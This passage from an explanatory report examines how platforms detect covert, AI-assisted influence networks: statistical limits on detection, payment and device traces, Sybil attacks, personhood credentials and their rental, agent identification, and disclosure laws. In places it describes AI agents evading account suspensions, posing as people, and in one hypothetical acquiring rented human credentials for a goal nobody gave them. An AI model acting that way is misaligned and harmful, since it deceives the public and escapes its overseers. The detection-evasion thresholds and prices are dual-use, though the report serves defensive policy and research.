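| Adding up several kinds of evidence over time | 49% | 21.5% | 0.6% |

The first method appeared perfect only when tested on familiar tactics. Tavakkoli and colleagues also found that data on connections between visitors, in the form they used, did not help detection. Removing these data from one combined detector raised its detection rate from 8% to 29%.

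The method in the last row detected large groups much more often than small ones. It caught no groups of 10 or 100, 31% of groups of 1,000 and 86% of groups of 10,000. The totals imply that at the largest size it caught at least 40 of the 50 groups with unfamiliar tactics. It raised no false alarms in the 40 harmless runs of that size, but 40 runs are too few to show that false alarms would be rare. Weak evidence may therefore add up enough to expose very large groups, even when their tactics are new.

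No amount of data helps if harmful and harmless groups leave exactly the same traces. If the two kinds of group are equally common, the best possible accuracy is

½ × (1 + *d*),

where *d* measures how much their observable activity differs, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. When *d* is 0.2, even a perfect detector is right only 60% of the time. When *d* is 0, it can only guess. The defender then needs another kind of information, or has to limit what each visitor can do.

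The visitors were simple scripts, so the study did not test how AI agents would adapt. Except in the mixed case, each run contained only one group's activity, so the detector, unlike one on a social platform, did not have to work out which visitors to examine together.

### Finding 100 accounts among a million

Detection is much harder when the group's members are not known in advance. Suppose 100 covert accounts each post 100 times about a local dispute and support one side in 55% of their posts, while independent users support that side in 50% of theirs on average.

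One covert account supports its side in about 55 of 100 posts, compared with 50 for an evenly split user. The standard error, which measures ordinary chance variation, is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 posts, so the account is only 1 standard error above the baseline. About 18% of evenly split users would support that side at least 55 times by chance. The whole group of 100 accounts supports its side in about 5,500 of 10,000 posts. Its standard error is 50 posts, so the group is 10 standard errors above the baseline. If an informant supplied the list of accounts, chance could not plausibly explain the excess.

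Without that list, 10 standard errors is far too little to identify the covert accounts. Among a million evenly split users, the 100 who happened to be most one-sided would each support the same side in about 70 of their 100 posts. Together, these innocent users would be about 39 standard errors above the baseline, so an analyst who searched for the most one-sided group would find them instead of the covert accounts.

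Log-evidence makes the comparison more exact. It is the natural logarithm of how much more probable the posts are if the accounts favour one side 55% of the time than if they split evenly. Each post by a covert account adds, on average,

0.55 × ln(0.55/0.50) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.50) ≈ 0.005.

The group's 10,000 posts therefore provide about 50 units of evidence. But a million accounts contain about 10⁴⁴² possible groups of 100, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 1,018. A group needs roughly that many units to stand out from the highest score that any other group reaches by chance. With 100 accounts, this takes about 2,000 posts per account, or 200 days at ten posts a day.

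A campaign may end long before a search of this kind has enough data. He and colleagues simulated a debate about abortion among 200 language models playing people, and added 80 agents that argued for the minority side. When the agents left after 30 of the 50 rounds, support for their side still ended 5.5 percentage points higher than without them. Each agent would have posted only about 30 times. Real people may be less easily swayed than language models.

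If an independent link between certain accounts gives the platform a reason to examine them together, the search can be much smaller. The table shows the same calculation for this case.

| What the platform searches | Possible groups | Log-evidence needed | Posts needed per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 100 accounts among a million | 10⁴⁴² | 1,018 | About 2,000 |
| Any 100 among 1,000 accounts from one supplier | 10¹⁴⁰ | 322 | About 640 |
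| 10,000 batches of 100 accounts that signed up together | 10,000 | 9 | About 20 |

These are minimums, and a cautious platform would want more. In the last case, the original 100 posts per account would be more than enough, since they provide 50 units of evidence and the search needs about nine. The link between the accounts has to come from something other than their opinions, because if the analyst had grouped them for agreeing, finding that they agreed would add no evidence.

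The test fails when many users genuinely share an opinion, even with a link and unlimited data. Suppose a tenth of the million users sincerely favour the same side in 55% of their posts. After 2,000 posts each, the analyst could identify most of the one-sided accounts, but about 100,000 of the one-sided accounts would be genuine and 100 covert. More posts would make the one-sidedness clearer but would not help the analyst tell the covert accounts from the genuine ones.

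Links can also correlate with opinions. The employees of a wind-turbine company may share an office network and honestly support a new wind farm. A platform could compare them with other people in the industry instead of with the general public, but only if it knew where they worked. Similarly, Di Marco and colleagues note that viral trends and shared identities can align when people act and what they pay attention to, without any plan.

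A shared unusual claim is better evidence of coordination than a shared common opinion. Thousands of people may support the wind farm, but few would independently invent the same story about a bribed councillor. This helps explain why similarity of meaning worked so well in the Telegram test. Similarity is less useful once real people start repeating the story.

### Infrastructure and money

Devices, internet connections and payments can provide the independent link that the search needs. None of the detector tests above included this kind of evidence, because outside researchers cannot obtain it. Information about its reliability comes from individual cases, which mostly involve operators who were caught.

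An operator whose AI writes well still has to obtain phones, email addresses and internet connections. IntelEye's co-founder said that most of the accounts the firm bought for its agents did not work, and GitHub immediately suspended the first two accounts that the Mythos 5 agent created. Meta reports that operators using AI still struggle to hide their technical traces.

These defences are far from complete. The agent's third GitHub account survived, and some of the operators described earlier kept their accounts' technical records apart. Agents could also take over the tedious work of keeping hundreds of accounts separate, which human operators often get wrong. A platform may then have to find the group through its behaviour first, which is harder.

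A campaign that buys advertising or trades can't easily avoid moving money. On Polymarket, for example, investigators traced a large network of wallets to one source of funds. An AI agent would also need funds, and better reasoning would not remove the record of a transfer on a public ledger. But an account that only posts and comments may never pay the platform anything. Its operator still has to pay other companies for accounts, connections and computing.

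Some of those companies sell manipulation, from extra likes to complete influence operations. Schroeder and colleagues want to make that market less profitable, for example by having platforms discount artificial engagement when they rank posts or share revenue. Such measures could work without identifying every customer, though platforms would still have to recognise the artificial engagement.

A supplier's records could expose many campaigns at once, but two customers of the same supplier may have nothing to do with each other. Even a direct payment shows only who funded the accounts. A trade union might pay for 100 members to use the same posting software, and its payments would link their accounts just as a covert operator's would. The platform would still have to check whether the accounts belonged to real people posting under their own names.

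## Can verified identity make up for weaker detection?

If a platform knew that every account belonged to a different person, it would have much less need to search for hidden groups, because one operator could not pass as a thousand people, however well an AI model wrote the posts. But it is hard to verify this without making everyone post under a legal name.

### Why strangers cannot prove they are separate

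Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, the 2002 paper that named the attack, considers computers that have no information about one another beyond the messages they exchange. Two of them can prove they are separate only by doing something that one computer could not do alone. For example, a forum might ask each new account to solve a puzzle that takes an old phone an hour. An attacker whose machine is 1,000 times as powerful could then pass as 1,000 members.

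Even that limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use the same machine to solve the puzzle for any number of accounts, one after another.

Letting members vouch for newcomers gives attackers other ways to get fake accounts in. If the forum admits anyone vouched for by three members, an attacker with three fake accounts inside can use them to vouch for any number of others. If members test newcomers at different times, an attacker with a single old phone can also get many accounts admitted. With 900 honest members, the attacker could approach a different three under each new name and collect 300 accounts.

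Douceur concluded that a system without a trusted authority would need participants with nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests of every identity, and more participants vouching for each newcomer than there are dishonest participants. He considered these conditions unrealistic on a large scale. Even SybilRank, which ranks accounts by their friendships, starts from accounts that staff have checked.

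Many systems implicitly depend on an authority. A phone check, for instance, relies on telephone companies to keep numbers scarce. An authority can also fail, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no method of ensuring that the authority gives each person only one identity. Platforms can require money or effort for each identity, or find someone to vouch for it, but neither works perfectly.

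### The price of 10,000 accounts

Phone checks are cheap to defeat because sellers will receive a platform's text message and pass on the code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index of these sellers' prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The average price was $0.08 for Facebook, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.11 for TikTok, according to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025).

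Prices also vary by country. Over the year to July 2025, a code cost $4.93 on average in Japan and $0.26 in the United States. The University of Cambridge, which launched the index, attributes high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo-ID rules. Such rules give little protection to a platform that also accepts numbers from Russia, where the average was $0.08.

The next table compares three defences using illustrative prices:

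- A phone code costs $0.10.
- A platform takes a $5 deposit for each account and keeps it if it discovers that the account is fake. It catches 20% of the fakes.
- A person charges $25 to lend out a credential that the issuer gives to each person only once.

| Defence | Cost of 10,000 accounts | Cost of 35 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Phone check | $1,000 | $3.50 |
| Deposit | $10,000 lost, $40,000 tied up | $35 lost, $140 tied up |
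| Credential, one account per person | $250,000 | $875 |
| Credential, three accounts per person | $83,350 | $300 |

The deposit works only as well as the platform's detection. If the platform caught none of the fakes, the attacker would eventually get all the money back. Honest users would also have to put up $5, which is harder for some than for others, and they would lose it if the platform wrongly flagged them.

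Requiring credentials would make a large operation expensive even if the platform detected nothing. If an attacker borrowed credentials from 10,000 people, the credentials expired every month, and each person charged $25 per renewal, the operation would cost $3 million a year. The attacker would also have to recruit all those people, any of whom might talk to a journalist.

Buying credentials would add little to the cost of a small operation. Credentials for the 35-account Iranian network aimed at Americans would have cost $875, far less than the fake Burke Institute spent on advertising. One-per-person credentials are therefore a much better defence against fake crowds than against a few well-made personas.

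### How a personhood credential works

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes how these credentials could work without revealing who holds them. The design relied on AI's inability to pass as a person offline or break state-of-the-art cryptography.

Suppose Marta wants to join a forum that allows one account per person.

1. **Enrolment.** Marta goes to an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that she is a real person and has not had a credential from it before. Her phone creates a secret key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which the issuer adds to a list. The issuer can record that someone has used her ID number without recording which key is hers.
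2. **Proof.** When she joins the forum, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that she holds a secret key matching one of the public keys on the list. The forum does not learn which one.
3. **Limit.** Her phone also combines the secret key with the forum's name to compute a code called a nullifier. The same key and name always produce the same code, so the forum would recognise a second attempt to join. A shop would receive a different code, and the two businesses could not tell from the codes that they had the same customer.
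4. **Renewal.** The credential expires after a while, or Marta has to show that she still controls it. This limits how long someone else can use a stolen or borrowed credential.

The code also makes suspensions more effective, because the forum could refuse Marta's code even if she came back with a new device or phone number, and it could do so without knowing her name.

Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one, so that no single institution decides who counts as a person. However, having several issuers loosens the limit on how many accounts one person can open. If a forum accepts four issuers and allows one account for each credential, Marta can open four accounts. In general, the most identities one person can have on a site is the sum of the limits set by the issuers the site accepts, as *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) shows for a similar system.

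### Credentials for rent

People can lend their credentials, as some did on Idena, a cryptocurrency network. Idena verified people with tests that everyone took at the same time, much as Douceur's argument requires. Porcelli recounts that organisers then gained control of many participants' keys, sometimes by paying for them. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. The tests could show that the participants were different people, but not that they were acting independently.

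An AI agent with money and a goal nobody gave it might acquire verified accounts without a human operator by renting credentials. Porcelli describes a marketplace where agents offer human workers paid tasks, including credential fraud and getting around authentication checks, with a median payment of $25.

Limiting each person to one account per service is the usual answer to account lending, but it gives people a reason not to lend only on services they use. Someone who lends out their only account on a forum can no longer use the forum, which matters to its users but not to someone who has never visited it. The borrower gains only one account in either case.

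Regular checks that the holder is still present would help more against theft than against lending, since a willing lender can look into the camera whenever asked. These checks are still at an early stage. World, a company-led project that verifies people by scanning their irises, has designed a face check that ties the result to a person's credential, but *BioBind* (2026) found that the specifications were still a draft beta on 31 October 2026. Porcelli also mentions tokens that would reveal their owner after too many uses, or expose a seller's secret to the buyer, but these are only designs.

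### Exclusion, surveillance and the power of issuers

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues. They suggest accepting several kinds of issuer, including some that use biometrics or rely on people vouching for one another, and keeping verification optional for basic services. But if verification is optional, covert operators can use unverified accounts. A platform could show unverified posts to fewer people, but this would also penalise people without documents and dissidents who are afraid to enrol.

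Enrolment doesn't have to reveal to a government what someone reads or writes. In Porcelli's design, a state that obtained the issuer's records could learn who held credentials and how often they collected new tokens, but not where they used them. But websites can still recognise people by their network address or browser. A dishonest site could also ask visitors for a photograph of their ID, claiming to need it to renew the credential. People who don't understand the cryptography may reasonably say less online, whatever protections the system promises.

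This privacy also makes investigation harder. If the same 100 people rented their credentials to an operator on five platforms, the platforms could not discover the overlap by comparing codes. They would have to find it through behaviour, shared devices or payments.

A government that issues credentials could deny them to its critics, cancel them, or issue them to people who do not exist. Fake credentials are a serious weakness because some of the best-resourced influence operations work for governments. A platform could stop accepting credentials from that country, but honest residents there would also lose their verification. Adler and colleagues recommend audits, published software and a choice of issuers. Audits may deter a company that issues credentials from abusing its position, but a state that runs influence operations is unlikely to let outsiders inspect its records.

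### What was available in late 2026

World is the largest system built to give each person one credential. By its own count, it has verified about 18 million people, compared with 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. It has also been looking for uses outside cryptocurrency. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) reports plans to expand World's ID across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World launched tools for banks in October, including verification of AI agents. Still, 18 million people are far too few for a large social platform to require the credential.

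The European Union could reach many more people, because each member state must offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. Each wallet will contain an identity record that is unique within that country. Porcelli explains that this does not yet limit each person to one account. A wallet must be able to give each service a pseudonym instead of a name, but a user can hold several pseudonyms for the same service, or delete one and get another. The European Commission has discussed limiting pseudonyms as a defence against troll farms, but the current wallet design does not support such a limit.

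Organisations also have to register before they can ask a wallet for information. Porcelli proposes that a single registered issuer check the wallet and hand out anonymous tokens that any website could accept. Developers could build the website's side now, but the issuer would have to wait until the wallets are available and it has registered.

Other systems check for something easier to obtain than a real person. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, and Apple use a standard called Privacy Pass to let people skip CAPTCHAs, but its tokens show only that a device is genuine or that someone has solved a challenge. PACT, which the browser maker Mozilla announced in June 2026, would let a browser prove that its user has something scarce, such as a subscription or a phone number. Porcelli objects that attackers pay no more for these than ordinary users do, and the market in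 phone verification codes suggests that some are very cheap.

### Agents that identify themselves

A website can ask programs to identify themselves instead of asking visitors to prove that they are human. Under Web Bot Auth, a standard in development, a program signs its requests with a key listed in a public directory, so the website can identify its operator. A related proposal, authenticated delegation, extends existing login standards so that an agent can show who authorised it and what it may do.

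An agent could also use a personhood credential to show that it acts for a real person without naming them. Suppose a buyer on an auction site has five agents make low offers to convince a seller that an item is worth little. If every agent had to present its owner's code for that site, the site would see that all five offers came from one person. Regulators could use similar codes to count the independent bidders in a market.

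Adler and colleagues expect people with honest purposes to identify their agents voluntarily, which would make unidentified agents look suspicious. This works only when people can tell they are dealing with an agent. A covert agent posing as a person looks like any other unverified user, and nobody expects a person to carry an agent's identifier.

### Real accounts run by programs

Personal agents make the distinction between people and programs less useful, because they can work through their users' own accounts. OpenAI launched one such agent, Dots, in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the announcement, each Dot has its own cloud computer, can work around the clock and connects to more than 4,000 apps. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. Its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that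 notices a price cut on a television its user recently bought and, once the user approves, asks the shop for a refund.

The shop would receive a genuine request from a real customer, although a program found the offer and contacted the shop. On a social platform, an account run this way might be active at four in the morning, reply within seconds and connect from a data centre. Investigators have treated such traces as signs of a fake account. In 2024, Adler and colleagues suggested that a service could look for users online at all hours to catch people secretly handing their accounts to AI. That test would now also catch people using an ordinary consumer product to run their accounts.

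Suppose 5,000 cyclists each ask a personal agent to post in support of a new bicycle lane. The agents run on the same model and on one company's servers, so the posts resemble one another and many appear within an hour. Now suppose a construction company pays 5,000 people $25 each, or $125,000 in total, to connect their accounts to an agent it controls, which argues for a new road. In both cases, the platform sees much the same pattern, and every account belongs to a different verified person who has agreed to let a program use it.

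Only the construction company's campaign hides who is behind it. Porcelli acknowledges that his system could not tell a rented token from one a person had given to their own assistant. The system allows both and limits how much each person can hand over. A record of who authorised the agent would not distinguish the two cases either, because the paid participants did authorise it.

The agent's provider might be able to tell the two apart, because the cyclists would write thousands of separate requests while the construction company would write one set of instructions. If the company ran an open-weight model on its own computers, no provider could check. Investigators would then have to look for the payments or find a participant willing to talk.

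### Making fake engagement pay less

Platforms don't always gain from removing fake accounts, because those accounts can increase the activity figures that attract advertisers. In its annual report for 2023, Meta estimated that about 10% of its monthly users were duplicate accounts and about 4% were false accounts. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to publish audited figures on bot traffic and to pay nothing for content that malicious swarms have spread. They doubt voluntary promises will be enough, and suggest barring noncompliant platforms from app stores or advertising markets.

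Withholding money can also do less harm than suspension when a detector is wrong. A genuine user whose likes count for less in a ranking can still post, though the loss matters to someone who earns a living from their posts. The measure would deter people who sell engagement or live on advertising revenue, but it would do little against a government agency, which expects to pay for its campaigns.

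### Opening the evidence to outsiders

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request data that very large platforms keep private, in order to study systemic risks in the EU, including risks to elections. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and it might well object on those grounds to sharing the device and login records that reveal covert networks.

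Even full access to one platform would not reveal a campaign spread across several. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, civil-society groups and international institutions. Its members would agree on common standards of evidence, collect limited data in ways that protect users' privacy, and let vetted researchers analyse it in controlled settings. They would also draw on journalists and whistleblowers. An impartial international body would investigate serious cross-border cases and publish verified reports, which regulators could use when deciding on penalties.

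The observatory's records could also help estimate how many networks go undiscovered, if they showed which discoveries began with a tip from another company. The observatory is still a proposal, and Schroeder and colleagues expect political resistance, partly because domestic politicians are often among the main sources of manipulation.

Researchers used the index of phone-code prices to study 61 national elections and found that prices for Telegram and WhatsApp tended to rise beforehand. They suspect that demand from influence operations caused the increase. Investigators could use a price rise to decide where to look, although it cannot identify a campaign.

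### Must an AI account say what it is?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The act, adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the start date. It also requires organisations to label AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. People using AI for personal, non-professional purposes do not have to label such text, so the cyclists in the example would probably be exempt.

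The United States has relied more on state laws. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that a federal disclosure bill introduced the year before had not passed. California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using an undisclosed bot to deceive people in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Operators who already use fake accounts are unlikely to obey such a law, but prosecutors can use it against firms they can identify. As enacted, the law defines a bot as an account whose actions are "all or substantially all" automated, so it might not cover an account that its owner uses in the morning and an agent uses for the rest of the day.
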